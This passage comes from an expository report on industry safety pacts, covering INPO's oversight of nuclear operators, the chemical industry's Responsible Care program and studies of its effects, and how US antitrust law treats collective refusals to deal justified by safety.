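Philadelphia Electric had removed operators and plant managers but, as far as Pate could see, nobody at head office. He argued that moving the same executives into new positions would not change the company's culture. He then asked the company to send his letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. NEIL was already entitled to INPO's evaluations, because it had made the company agree in 1984 to share them as a condition of insurance.

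Austin resigned within weeks. Everett personally committed himself to reform in Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988), but he left that spring too. The plant restarted in 1989 under new leadership.

Admirers of INPO often cite the case, but it also shows how weak private pressure could be. Two years of bad ratings and personal warnings had failed to change the company before whistleblowers and the NRC stopped the reactor. By the time Pate's letter had its effect, the company was already losing money every day the plant stood idle. The letter directed the blame at the executives, which an outsider without INPO's inspection records would have struggled to do.

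### Why operators could not defect

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has never needed its members to turn away profitable business, so they have little of the temptation to defect that members of other pacts face. In the 1980s most of its members were regulated monopolies with separate territories. A company gained little when another's plant closed, and it could not win customers by skimping on its own inspections.

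A company would also have gained very little by leaving INPO. It could not move its reactor abroad or run it without an NRC license. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry property insurance for stabilizing and cleaning up a plant after an accident, and no other insurer could easily have replaced NEIL's coverage. A company that quit would have had to explain its decision to its insurer and the NRC.

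Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the 2000s. The NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time and every operator belonged to INPO, so there is no comparison group to separate the two effects. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's lid, which INPO's inspections and the NRC had both missed.

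### A chemical pact without penalties

Chemical companies had a similar reason to act together. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The American chemical manufacturers' association responded at the end of the 1980s with Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to join.

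The program had six codes with more than 100 practices, covering areas such as pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbors. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but set no target amounts. Each company graded its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member but had never expelled one for breaking the codes. An expelled company would have lost only its membership, because the association did not control the company's customers, insurance or license.

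King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used the reports of toxic emissions that companies must file with the federal government, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The program included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

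Big plants emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated the emissions E* to expect from a plant with s employees in a given sector and year, and compared them with its actual emissions E:

E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

relative emissions = E − E*

If a plant emits 120 units when a typical plant of its size and type would emit 100, its relative emissions are 20. If it emits 110 the next year, when the typical figure is 95, its relative emissions fall to 15, an improvement of 5. The study standardized these differences to compare sectors, and averaged them across each firm's plants.

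Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the program began, and they improved no faster than non-members afterward. In the simplest comparison, they improved more slowly. That difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, a method that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report great progress while improving no faster than competitors outside the program.

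King and Lenox concluded that some firms had joined the program for the reputation without doing the work it required. They contrasted it with INPO, which had twice taken its own assessments to the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Lenox also thought the program cost its members little, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Dirtier firms may have joined because they needed help, and then found it harder than others to improve. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this bias. For example, a company might join because of local pressure on its New Jersey plant, which would also enroll its Louisiana plant for reasons unrelated to pollution there. Using this kind of variation among 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they again found no reduction in pollution. In their 2013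 version, they estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both methods found a reduction. The results for accidents and emissions probably differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Companies may therefore need little more than good advice to prevent explosions but may need a penalty before they reduce emissions.

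The program seems to have protected the industry's reputation, as its members had wanted, even though they did not cut pollution faster than other firms. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others after the program began.

### What certification changed

The association first tried peer review, starting in 1996, but the reviewers did not check whether companies were obeying the law. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a test of the program's promise of openness. In 1998 a consumer group telephoned member plants with questions about their safety policies, and only a quarter were willing and able to give the information that the program required.

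In 2002 the association approved certification by independent auditors, which members had to obtain from 2005 and renew every three years. Researchers could therefore compare the change in members' plants after 2005 with the change in other chemical plants over the same years.

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado made this comparison for 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2019). Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no detectable effect on accidents at 1,136 plants (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, 2018). The earlier draft by Li and colleagues suggests that the safety gains came mostly in the program's first years, or that other companies had since caught up.

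These results don't show that sanctions fail, because certification did very little to strengthen them. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its environmental and safety goals, so a company with high emissions could pass if its system was well documented. A program in which auditors measured emissions and the association was willing to expel the worst performers would have been a fairer test of King and Lenox's argument.

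Responsible Care still operates. The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, reports that members' injury and illness rates fell by more than 24% between 2017 and 2024. This figure has the same weakness as the progress reports of the 1990s, because it comes without rates for comparable non-members.

### How the four compare

| | Film | Comics | Nuclear power | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
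| Coverage | At least 70% of first-run cinemas in large cities | Most newsstand wholesalers, though they still carried Dell | All nuclear operators and their main property insurer | Most of the industry's output, but nothing that outsiders needed |
| Cost to signatories | Low until cinemas had to compete for films and audiences | Low, because other comics filled the racks | Inspections, loaned staff and repairs, but little lost business | Low, because members set their own targets |
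| Government backing | Fear of censorship, which faded after 1952 | Senate hearings, but no federal law | A regulator that can close a plant | Pollution and safety laws, but no agency enforced the codes |
| Cause of decline | Studios lost their cinemas, and films without a seal made money | Comic shops bypassed the wholesalers | Still operating | Still operating, with weak effects on pollution from the start |

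The film and comics pacts failed when producers found another way to reach customers, while the soy pact failed because a state made membership expensive. Neither has happened to INPO, since a reactor owner can't get around the NRC. INPO's strength therefore depends partly on the NRC's. Participants in a February 2026 discussion warned that recent developments had put the NRC's independence in question, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's summary, *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026). They suggested that INPO could publicly support a strong regulator.

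## How American antitrust law judges a collective refusal

Members of the strongest pacts controlled something their targets could not replace, such as first-run cinemas or reactor insurance. That control also increases the members' risk in an American court. The court has to decide whether the firms agreed to refuse, which legal test applies to the agreement, and what the target can recover.

### Proving an agreement

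Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so a company acting alone can usually drop a supplier or customer for any reason. A company with a monopoly has less freedom. In 1951 the Supreme Court ruled against an Ohio newspaper for refusing advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new local radio station.

A company can also turn its own policy into an agreement by recruiting others. The drug maker Parke, Davis stopped supplying retailers that ignored its suggested prices. It got wholesalers to cut them off, and told retailers that one of their leading competitors would comply if they did. In 1960 the Court found that these actions went beyond a refusal by one firm.

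A signed pact proves that the firms agreed. Without one, the target has to prove the agreement from the firms' behavior, and two cases about cinemas show how much the outcome depends on the circumstances.

*Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States*, a 1939 U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned letters that the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent to eight film distributors in July 1934. He wanted them to stop cheaper cinemas from charging less than 25 cents for films that had already played at his own, and from showing his main films in double bills. Most of those cinemas charged 15 cents or less. Each letter named all eight distributors as addressees, so each distributor knew that the others had received the same demands.

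The distributors went along with the plan, and the government had no evidence that they had discussed it with one another. The Court still upheld the finding that they had conspired. It was enough that each distributor knew the plan called for joint action and then took part in it. The Court also counted the distributors' weak evidence against them because they could have produced stronger evidence.

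Film distributors won *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp. et al*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1954. The Crest, a modern cinema about six miles from downtown Baltimore, had asked each distributor separately for first-run films. All refused and gave much the same reasons, including that the Crest could draw on less than a tenth of a downtown cinema's audience. A jury believed them, although courts had already found that the same companies conspired over film runs elsewhere. The Court let the verdict stand and held that parallel behavior, even when firms know they are acting alike, is evidence of an agreement but not an offense in itself.

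A Texas distributor that accepted the demands alone would have risked losing the cheaper cinemas' business, so accepting made much more sense if the others did too. In Baltimore, each distributor had a reason to turn the Crest down whatever the others did.

Careful firms often want a safety pact because refusing alone would cost them too much, but a court may treat a refusal that makes sense only if rivals also refuse as a sign of agreement. Browser makers are in a stronger position because each has its own reason to reject a certificate authority that endangers its users. A plaintiff could still cite Mozilla's acceptance of Google's "consensus date" for Symantec as a sign of agreement.

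A public invitation can lead to an agreement. Suppose a chief executive announces that the company will stop supplying a target as soon as its competitors do, and the competitors all stop within a week. The target could argue that they accepted the offer by acting on it. If nobody accepts, there is no agreement and Section 1 doesn't apply, but the FTC can still act under its own statute. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a public call with investors to propose ending a price war with its only rival.

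Sharing a list of companies to avoid can also violate antitrust law. In 1914 the Supreme Court ruled against associations of lumber retailers that had circulated the names of wholesalers who sold directly to consumers. No retailer had promised to boycott the listed wholesalers, but the Court concluded that the list was meant to cause a boycott. In 1925 it allowed cement makers to tell one another which customers were behind on their bills, because each maker still decided for itself whether to give credit. The soy traders' list of farms is closer to the lumber list, while the oil companies' tanker reports are closer to the cement makers' records because they describe a ship's condition and leave each charterer to decide whether to hire it.

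Monitoring members' compliance with a pact creates more evidence of the agreement. In 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court found that General Motors and its Los Angeles dealers had acted together to stop sales through discount outlets. The Court considered their conduct more than parallel because they had obtained promises from dealers not to supply the discounters and then worked together to enforce those promises. Auditors who check each signatory's supplier list strengthen a pact in the same way, but the target could use their reports to prove the agreement.

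### Getting past the first motion

A target that only suspects an agreement may lose its case before it can obtain evidence. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused four regional companies, which allegedly controlled at least 90% of local service in 48 states, of conspiring to obstruct new competitors and stay out of one another's territories. The customers cited the companies' similar behavior and a remark by Qwest's chief executive that competing in another company's territory might make a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right".

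The Court ruled that the complaint should be dismissed because it did not allege enough facts to suggest an agreement. Each company had obvious reasons of its own to resist newcomers. The Court was also concerned about the cost of discovery, which can push defendants to settle even a weak case. During discovery, each side must hand over documents and answer questions.

The complaint must contain enough facts to support a reasonable expectation that discovery will turn up evidence of an agreement, but it does not have to show that an agreement is probable. A meeting, a joint announcement or a sudden change of policy by several firms on the same day might be enough.

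At trial, the target has to go further and offer evidence that tends to rule out independent action. In a 1984 case, the herbicide maker Monsanto had dropped a discount distributor after rival distributors complained. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a plaintiff needs more evidence than the complaints and the termination that followed, but the distributor had such evidence and won. By the same reasoning, a supplier may listen to warnings that a customer is dangerous and then decide to stop serving it.

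### How the per se rule grew and shrank

If there was an agreement, the choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason often decides the case, because only the rule of reason requires the target to prove harm to competition. Michael Carrier, an American law professor, counted 222 rule-of-reason cases decided between 1999 and 2009 and found that plaintiffs failed to show such harm in 97% of them.

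The per se rule was at its broadest in *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959). George Klor sold refrigerators, radios and televisions on Mission Street in San Francisco, next door to a branch of the Broadway-Hale department store chain. He alleged that Broadway-Hale had used its buying power to get ten manufacturers, including General Electric and RCA, and their distributors to refuse to sell to him or to sell to him only on bad terms.

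The defendants did not dispute this but replied that hundreds of other shops sold the same kinds of appliances, some within a few blocks, so the public had lost nothing. Two lower courts agreed and treated the matter as a private quarrel, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that a group boycott is illegal even if the victim is "just one merchant" whose loss makes little difference to the economy, because a monopoly can also grow by eliminating small firms one at a time.

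Read literally, *Klor's* would condemn almost any collective refusal, including the expulsion of a member that broke a sensible rule. In 1985 the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed that rule in the case of Pacific Stationery, the retailer whose purchasing cooperative had expelled it. The Court found that in the boycotts it had previously condemned, firms had usually tried to hurt competitors by cutting them off, or by making suppliers or customers do so. The target had often lost something it needed to compete, and the boycotters had often dominated the market. The boycotters generally had no plausible argument that the refusal would make the market work better.

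A refusal does not need all of these features to be illegal per se. But a plaintiff that challenges its expulsion from a buying cooperative must at least show that the cooperative has market power or controls something essential to competition. Pacific had shown neither. The cooperative had annual sales of $5.8 million, less than Pacific's own, and it helped small shops compete with large ones by buying and storing goods in bulk. It also needed enforceable rules. Requiring members to report a change of ownership, for example, could help it judge whether they would pay their bills.

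Under the Court's ruling, Pacific could still argue that the cooperative had used the reporting rule as a pretext to punish Pacific for its wholesale business. A court could infer from such a pretext that the cooperative meant to suppress competition, but it would have to consider this under the rule of reason. The per se rule can also apply when a group still trades with a competitor, if its terms are so much worse that they put the competitor at a severe disadvantage.

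A year later, in a case about dentists who refused to send X-rays to insurers, the Court said that it had generally limited the per se rule to firms with market power that boycott suppliers or customers to stop them from dealing with a competitor. The Court narrowed the rule again in *NYNEX Corp. v. Discon, Inc.* (1998). Discon removed old telephone equipment for a New York telephone company. It alleged that the company's purchasing arm had switched from Discon to a more expensive rival, AT&T Technologies, which secretly paid back part of the price at the end of the year. Regulators, unaware of the rebate, allegedly let the telephone company pass the inflated cost on to its customers. Discon said that it had refused to join the fraud, lost the business and closed.

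The Court accepted that such a scheme would hurt telephone customers, but unanimously held that the per se rule against boycotts did not apply. That rule applies only when direct competitors have agreed with one another. The Court said *Klor's* met this condition because the appliance makers had agreed among themselves to hurt a competitor of the store that pressed them. In Discon's case, one buyer had made a deal with one seller, so Discon had to prove harm to competition itself, not only to its own business. The Court reasoned that if every improper choice of supplier were illegal per se, companies would be afraid to switch suppliers.

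These cases leave the per se rule fairly narrow. It is most likely to apply when competitors that have market power, or control something a rival needs, agree to cut that rival off and cannot give a plausible reason why the market would benefit.

Of the pacts described earlier, the comics seal best fits the per se rule. Publishers made the rules for their own competitors, and wholesalers kept most comics without the seal off the newsstands. A court would have less reason to apply the per se rule to the soy traders or clothing brands, because their targets were suppliers. That could change if a farmer or factory owner showed that the buyers had used the pact to force down prices.

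Even under the rule of reason, the signatories may not be able to defend a refusal by showing that it improves safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

### Refusing through a standard or a certificate

Firms that leave the decision to a testing body can still fall under the boycott cases, as the facts in *Radiant Burners* (1961) show. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and makers of gas equipment, tested burners and gave its seal to those that passed. Radiant Burners submitted its ceramic burner twice and did not get the seal. In a complaint that the U.S. Supreme Court summarized, the company alleged that its burner was safer and more efficient than some that had passed, that the tests were not objective, and that its competitors influenced them.

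In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company*, utilities allegedly refused to supply gas for burners without the association's seal. A failed test alone might have left Radiant free to persuade customers that the association was wrong, but the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that nobody would buy a burner, however good, without gas to burn in it. The Court ruled only that the company could sue, and did not decide whether the burner was safe or the tests were rigged.

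Lower courts have since been much more lenient toward groups that publish an opinion and let buyers decide for themselves. In 1988 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the American Petroleum Institute by a maker of oil-well pump rods that had waited a long time for the institute's certification. Oil companies were free to buy the rods without the certificate, and the court found no evidence that the institute had tried to stop them.

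A standard-setter can also be liable when a few people misuse its name. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982) concerned a society of more than 90,000 engineers. The society's codes were advisory, but many federal, state and local rules incorporated them. Hydrolevel made a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, and had begun to win customers from the dominant seller, McDonnell & Miller.

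An executive of McDonnell & Miller was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He and the chairman helped plan an inquiry asking the society whether a fuel cutoff with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, met the code. The chairman then drafted the society's response letter, which suggested that such a device might be dangerous. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the letter to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

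The society was liable even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it, because the men had appeared to outsiders to act with its authority. The U.S. Supreme Court also held that the society's nonprofit status did not weaken the case against it. The ruling gives a certifying body a strong reason to keep people away from decisions about their employers' competitors, since it may have to pay damages if they abuse its name.

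*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a 1980 vote on the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code, which many American governments adopt as law. The proposal would have allowed plastic pipe for electrical wiring, where steel was the usual material. Steel producers, led by Allied Tube, spent more than $100,000 to bring 230 new members to the association's meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded Indian Head, a maker of plastic pipe, $3.8 million in damages, before trebling.

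Companies may jointly ask a government for a law that hurts their rivals without violating the Sherman Act. Allied Tube argued that this freedom covered its campaign because so many governments copied the code. The Court disagreed because the association was a private body and some of those voting had a financial interest in the outcome. It ruled against Allied Tube even though the new members had followed the letter of the association's rules.

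The Court recognized that safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure prevents interested members from biasing the result. A safety pact would therefore carry less legal risk if it used published tests and judges who do not compete with the companies they judge. Leaving buyers free to ignore the verdict would reduce the risk further, but it would also weaken the refusal.

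### What a hearing can and cannot do

The New York Stock Exchange made its members cut their telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer, without giving him notice, a hearing or a reason. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court treated the refusal as a per se violation of the Sherman Act unless securities law protected it. Congress had given the exchange the job of regulating its members, which protected some of its decisions from antitrust law, but not one made this unfairly.

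Some lower courts took *Silver* to mean that any industry group could avoid the per se rule by holding a hearing, and that a group that held none was more likely to violate the rule. A federal appeals court ruled for Pacific Stationery partly for this reason. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reading in 1985 because *Silver* had depended on the special role of a stock exchange under federal law. In other cases, whether a group held a hearing does not change whether its refusal is per se illegal or lawful.

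A fair procedure still has practical value because written reasons and a chance to reply make it harder for the target to argue later that safety was a pretext. Entrust received both and Pacific received neither, so Entrust would find that argument much harder to make. But records of the procedure can hurt the signatories if they show members discussing how many customers they expect to gain.

### Whether a political aim protects the refusal

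In 1966 Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, began boycotting the town's white merchants. Their demands included desegregated schools and the hiring of Black police officers. Some merchants sued in 1969, and a state court ordered the boycott's organizers and participants to pay more than $1.25 million. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that the First Amendment protected the peaceful parts of the boycott and that the merchants could recover only the losses caused by violence or threats of violence.

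The lawyers in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) also said they were acting for a constitutional cause. They defended poor people accused of crimes in Washington, D.C., for $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In 1983 about 100 of them stopped taking new cases until the city raised their pay. The criminal courts soon nearly broke down, and the city agreed to pay $35 an hour.

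The lawyers argued that better pay would give poor defendants better representation. The Court did not deny that the cause might be good, but the lawyers had boycotted the city to raise their own incomes, whereas the people of Port Gibson had sought no special economic advantage. The Court also applied the per se rule without asking whether the lawyers had market power, because their refusal was a way to fix a price.

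A safety pact between companies falls between the two cases. The soy traders gave up purchases and did not ask farmers for a lower price. But they also wanted to protect their own sales, which makes them harder to compare with the residents of Port Gibson. If manufacturers cut off a competitor and then win its customers, their case is closer to the lawyers', even if they believe the competitor is dangerous.

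Other rulings do not settle whether a safety motive protects a collective refusal to deal. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that the Sherman Act did not cover a campaign by the National Organization for Women to keep conventions out of states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. The organization did not compete with anyone in those states. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that American dockworkers had broken labor law by refusing to handle Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan, although their aim was purely political and they stood to gain nothing. Companies can be fairly confident that they may jointly criticize a target or ask the government to regulate it. They have much weaker grounds for thinking that a safety motive makes an agreement to stop trading with it protected speech.

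### Who can sue and for how much

The target of the refusal is the most obvious plaintiff. Federal law lets anyone recover three times the loss that an antitrust violation caused to their "business or property", plus a reasonable attorney's fee. The U.S. Supreme Court notes that tripling raised the jury's award in the Monsanto case from $3.5 million to $10.5 million. The target can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could end the refusal long before a damages trial.

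The loss has to be an antitrust injury, meaning that it comes from the harm to competition that makes the conduct illegal. In 1977 the Court rejected a claim by bowling-alley owners who complained that a large company had bought failing rival alleys and kept them open. The owners had lost profits because they faced more competition. The requirement applies even if the agreement is illegal per se, though a target that its rivals have shut out of the market should usually be able to meet it.

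The target must also separate the damage the pact caused from losses it would have suffered anyway. If its profits fell by $80 million after an accident, and it would have lost $30 million of that because customers left on their own, its proven harm is $50 million.

People who bought directly from a violator can sue if the violation raised the price they paid. Those who bought through a middleman generally can't recover damages under federal law, but many states let them sue under state law.

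Since 1976, federal law has allowed state attorneys general to claim triple damages on behalf of their states' residents. They can also sue over the state's own purchases, seek an injunction and enforce state antitrust law. A signatory may therefore face claims from several states as well as from the target. The FTC can order firms to stop, and the Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases. The department has reserved criminal charges mostly for price fixing, bid rigging and market division, so it would be unusual for it to prosecute firms for a safety refusal they announced openly. It would be more likely to prosecute a boycott that enforced a secret price agreement.

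When the government wins a case, private plaintiffs can sometimes use the judgment as evidence, but they still have to connect it to their own losses. The owner of the Crest theater tried to rely on the government's earlier victory over the same film distributors. That case had not established a conspiracy in Baltimore at the time the Crest was losing money.

Suppose a target proves $50 million of harm against five signatories, and only one of them can pay. The court triples the damages to $150 million. Each signatory is liable for the full amount, so the target can collect all of it from the solvent one. That company would then pay 15 times the $10 million it would have paid if the five had shared the actual harm equally, plus the target's legal fees.

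A defendant that pays more than its share of an antitrust judgment can't make the others reimburse it, because the Supreme Court held in 1981 that federal antitrust law gives defendants no right to contribution. Defendants can agree in advance to share a judgment, but such an agreement is worth little when the others have no money.

A settlement by one defendant only slightly reduces what the others owe. If the damages are $50 million and one defendant settles for $10 million before trial, courts normally subtract the settlement after tripling the damages, which leaves $140 million. Subtracting it first would leave three times $40 million, or $120 million. The last defendant to hold out bears the difference, so each has a reason to settle early.

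The solvent company may want to settle even if it will probably win. With a one-in-five chance of losing the whole $150 million, its expected loss is $30 million before legal costs, so it might reasonably pay $25 million to end the case. A rich company thinking of joining a pact would have to consider this risk as well as the trade it would give up. That company's participation is likely to matter most to the pact's success, because the target would lose the most business from its refusal.

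## Whether safety can justify a collective refusal

A company facing triple damages for refusing to deal will want to argue that the target was dangerous. American courts have heard defences of this kind since the 1940s and rejected nearly all of them. Such defences have more scope under European law, but not when the firms aimed to drive out a competitor.

### The dress designers' guild

In the 1930s, makers of expensive women's dresses complained that other manufacturers sold cheaper copies of their designs. Neither patents nor copyright covered the designs, so the makers formed the Fashion Originators' Guild of America to stop what they called "style piracy."

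The Fashion Originators' Guild of America had the enforcement tools that a safety pact would need. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), the guild registered its members' designs and sent inspectors into stores to look for copies. One tribunal decided whether a suspect dress was a copy, and another heard appeals. The guild listed uncooperative shops on red cards and cooperative shops on white ones, then sent both sets to the manufacturers, who could not sell to a red-carded shop. It also audited its members' books and, after imposing a $1,500 fine, warned that the next would be $5,000. According to the appeals court's 1940 opinion in *Fashion Originators Guild v. Federal Trade Com'n*, a shop that wanted to keep its supplies had to return copies to whoever had sold them and accept the decisions of a "Piracy Committee".

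The guild's 176 dressmakers sold more than 60% of the dresses that wholesaled at $10.75 or more, and most shops needed to stock some of them. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, more than half of them only because of the threat. Some textile makers joined in by selling fabric only to dressmakers who sold only to cooperating shops. This was a secondary refusal, since a dressmaker who had copied nothing could lose its fabric supply.

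The dressmakers' guild argued that copying was wrongful and that its boycott hurt only the wrongdoers. It also offered evidence that the boycott was necessary and had benefited manufacturers, workers, shops and shoppers. The FTC declined to hear much of this evidence, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that it didn't have to. The Court reasoned that because the members had set out to destroy a competing kind of business, it didn't matter whether their methods were reasonable, just as it doesn't matter whether a price set by a price-fixing ring is reasonable. Even if every state had treated copying as a legal wrong, the members could not legally have combined to punish it.

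The Court also objected that the guild had become a private government with its own rules and courts. This is a problem for a safety pact, because the tribunals and appeals that make its decisions fairer could also expose it to that objection. The guild also regulated its members' discounts and the days on which they held special sales, which made it easier to distrust.

The Fashion Originators' Guild may still have had a real grievance. In Columbia Law School's *A Lost Story of Fashion Week*, the law professor Scott Hemphill says that many of the designers were barely making a living and, without protection from copyists, had to close. They could have asked Congress for that protection, but they could not legally create it themselves through a boycott.

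A safety pact faces the objection that its signatories are taking over the state's role. If the target's conduct is legal, they are imposing a rule that the legislature has not passed, and if it is illegal, they are punishing an offence that the authorities should deal with. Brazil's Supreme Court took a different view when it declared the soy pact constitutional, even though the pact went further than the Forest Code.

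### The engineers' safety argument

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers told the U.S. Supreme Court that its code of ethics protected the public from unsafe buildings. The code bound the society's 69,000 members, and from 1964 it barred them from giving a client any price that would allow a comparison between engineers. The client had to choose one engineer by background and reputation before discussing the fee. If they couldn't agree on a fee, the client could start again with another engineer.

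The society argued that careful design takes time, and that an engineer who had won a job with a very low bid would be tempted to cut the work short, putting the public at risk. The trial court made no finding on whether competitive bidding had ever led to dangerous work, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that it didn't need to.

The Court pointed out that the ban could protect safety in this way only by keeping fees up, so the society's defence confirmed the harm to competition. The Court called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition generally produces better and safer goods as well as cheaper ones, and a court could not reopen that question for one industry.

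The Court feared that an exception for dangerous products would have no limit, because badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people. An industry that needs an exception can ask Congress, which has granted exceptions to farm cooperatives and insurers, among others. An engineer may refuse to quote for a job before understanding it, and a client may decide that quality matters more than price. The society went wrong by making that decision for every client.

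Under this reasoning, the safety argument would fail even if the facts supported it. But the reasoning applies most directly to the claim that competition itself is dangerous. The society's rule was also very broad, covering both simple and complex jobs and both expert and novice clients. The Court left the society free to propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

### Dentists, chiropractors and the quality of care

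Some dentists in Indiana made a similar argument about X-rays. Insurers had begun to pay only for the cheapest adequate treatment, and they asked dentists to send X-rays with their claims to check what a patient needed. The dentists in *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1986) agreed among themselves to refuse. They said that an X-ray alone was a poor basis for a diagnosis and that an insurer relying on one might deny patients the care they needed.

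The federation had fewer than 100 members, but they included about two-thirds of the dentists in and around Lafayette and nearly all the specialists around Anderson. Insurers there had to send someone to the dentist's office or give up checking. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule of reason and still condemned the refusal. The dentists claimed that patients and insurers would make dangerous choices if they had the information they wanted, which the Court saw as the same argument the engineers had made.

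The defence also failed on the evidence, because the federation had not shown that any patient had suffered from an insurer's decision. Clerks used the X-rays only to pick out doubtful claims, and a licensed dentist reviewed a claim before the insurer turned it down. One of the federation's founders had earlier told colleagues that "the name of the game is money". By considering the evidence, the Court left a slight possibility that proof of harm to patients might matter in another case, but it didn't say it would.

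The American Medical Association (AMA) had a better chance of justifying its refusal, because an appeals court had created a defence to fit its case. Its code of ethics forbade doctors to associate professionally with "unscientific practitioners". In 1963 the AMA set up a Committee on Quackery to work against chiropractors, who treat pain mainly by manipulating the spine, and in 1966 it labelled their profession an unscientific cult. Doctors could not refer patients to chiropractors, accept patients from them or teach at their colleges. Four chiropractors eventually won a court order against the AMA, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990).

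The jury at the first trial sided with the AMA. The appeals court threw out that verdict in 1983 because the jury could consider the public interest in general. It told the trial court to consider a narrower defence based on patient care. The AMA would have to show that it had acted out of a genuine and reasonable concern for scientific method in treating patients, and that it could not have met this concern in a way that restricted competition less.

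At the second trial, the judge found that the AMA had not shown its concern to be reasonable throughout the period from 1966 to 1980. The AMA had conceded in 1979 that some chiropractic treatment had therapeutic value, but it kept the rule for another year. It also failed to show that nothing milder than a national boycott would have worked. One milder option was the rule it later adopted, which let each doctor decide whether a referral would help the patient. An internal memorandum containing the phrase "the elimination of chiropractic" also weakened the AMA's case.

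The trial judge did not hold against the AMA its attempts to influence legislation or to inform the public about chiropractic. Two other medical organizations escaped liability because they had made their decisions independently.

Firms that wanted to use the patient-care defence for a safety pact would have to keep their evidence up to date and explain why it was not enough to publish a warning and let each firm act on it. The Supreme Court has never adopted the defence, and the same appeals court found that it did not protect the AMA.

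### Rules that help buyers

These defendants mostly argued that competition would lead people to make bad choices. A signatory has a better argument if buyers want safe products but can't tell which ones are safe, because a safety rule may then help the market work.

Suppose a safe machine costs 100 to make and is worth 120 to a buyer, while a dangerous one costs 60 and is worth 70. If half the machines are safe and buyers can't tell which ones, they will pay no more than the average value of 95. The makers of safe machines would lose 5 on each sale, so they stop selling. Only dangerous machines remain, and each sale creates a gain of 10 for the buyer and seller to share. If a rule kept the dangerous machines off the market, each sale would create a gain of 20.

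Now suppose buyers can tell the machines apart, but the dangerous one hurts only the neighbours. It still costs 60, is worth 110 to its buyer, and does the neighbours 80 of harm. The buyer and seller together gain 50 from a dangerous machine and only 20 from a safe one, so they choose the dangerous one, at a net loss to society of 30. A ban would make society better off by 50 per machine, but the buyer and seller would together lose 30.

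American antitrust law can count a safety gain in favour of a collective refusal when the gain goes to buyers, but probably not when it goes to bystanders. This matters because safety norms often exist to protect bystanders, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant, who do not buy its chemicals.

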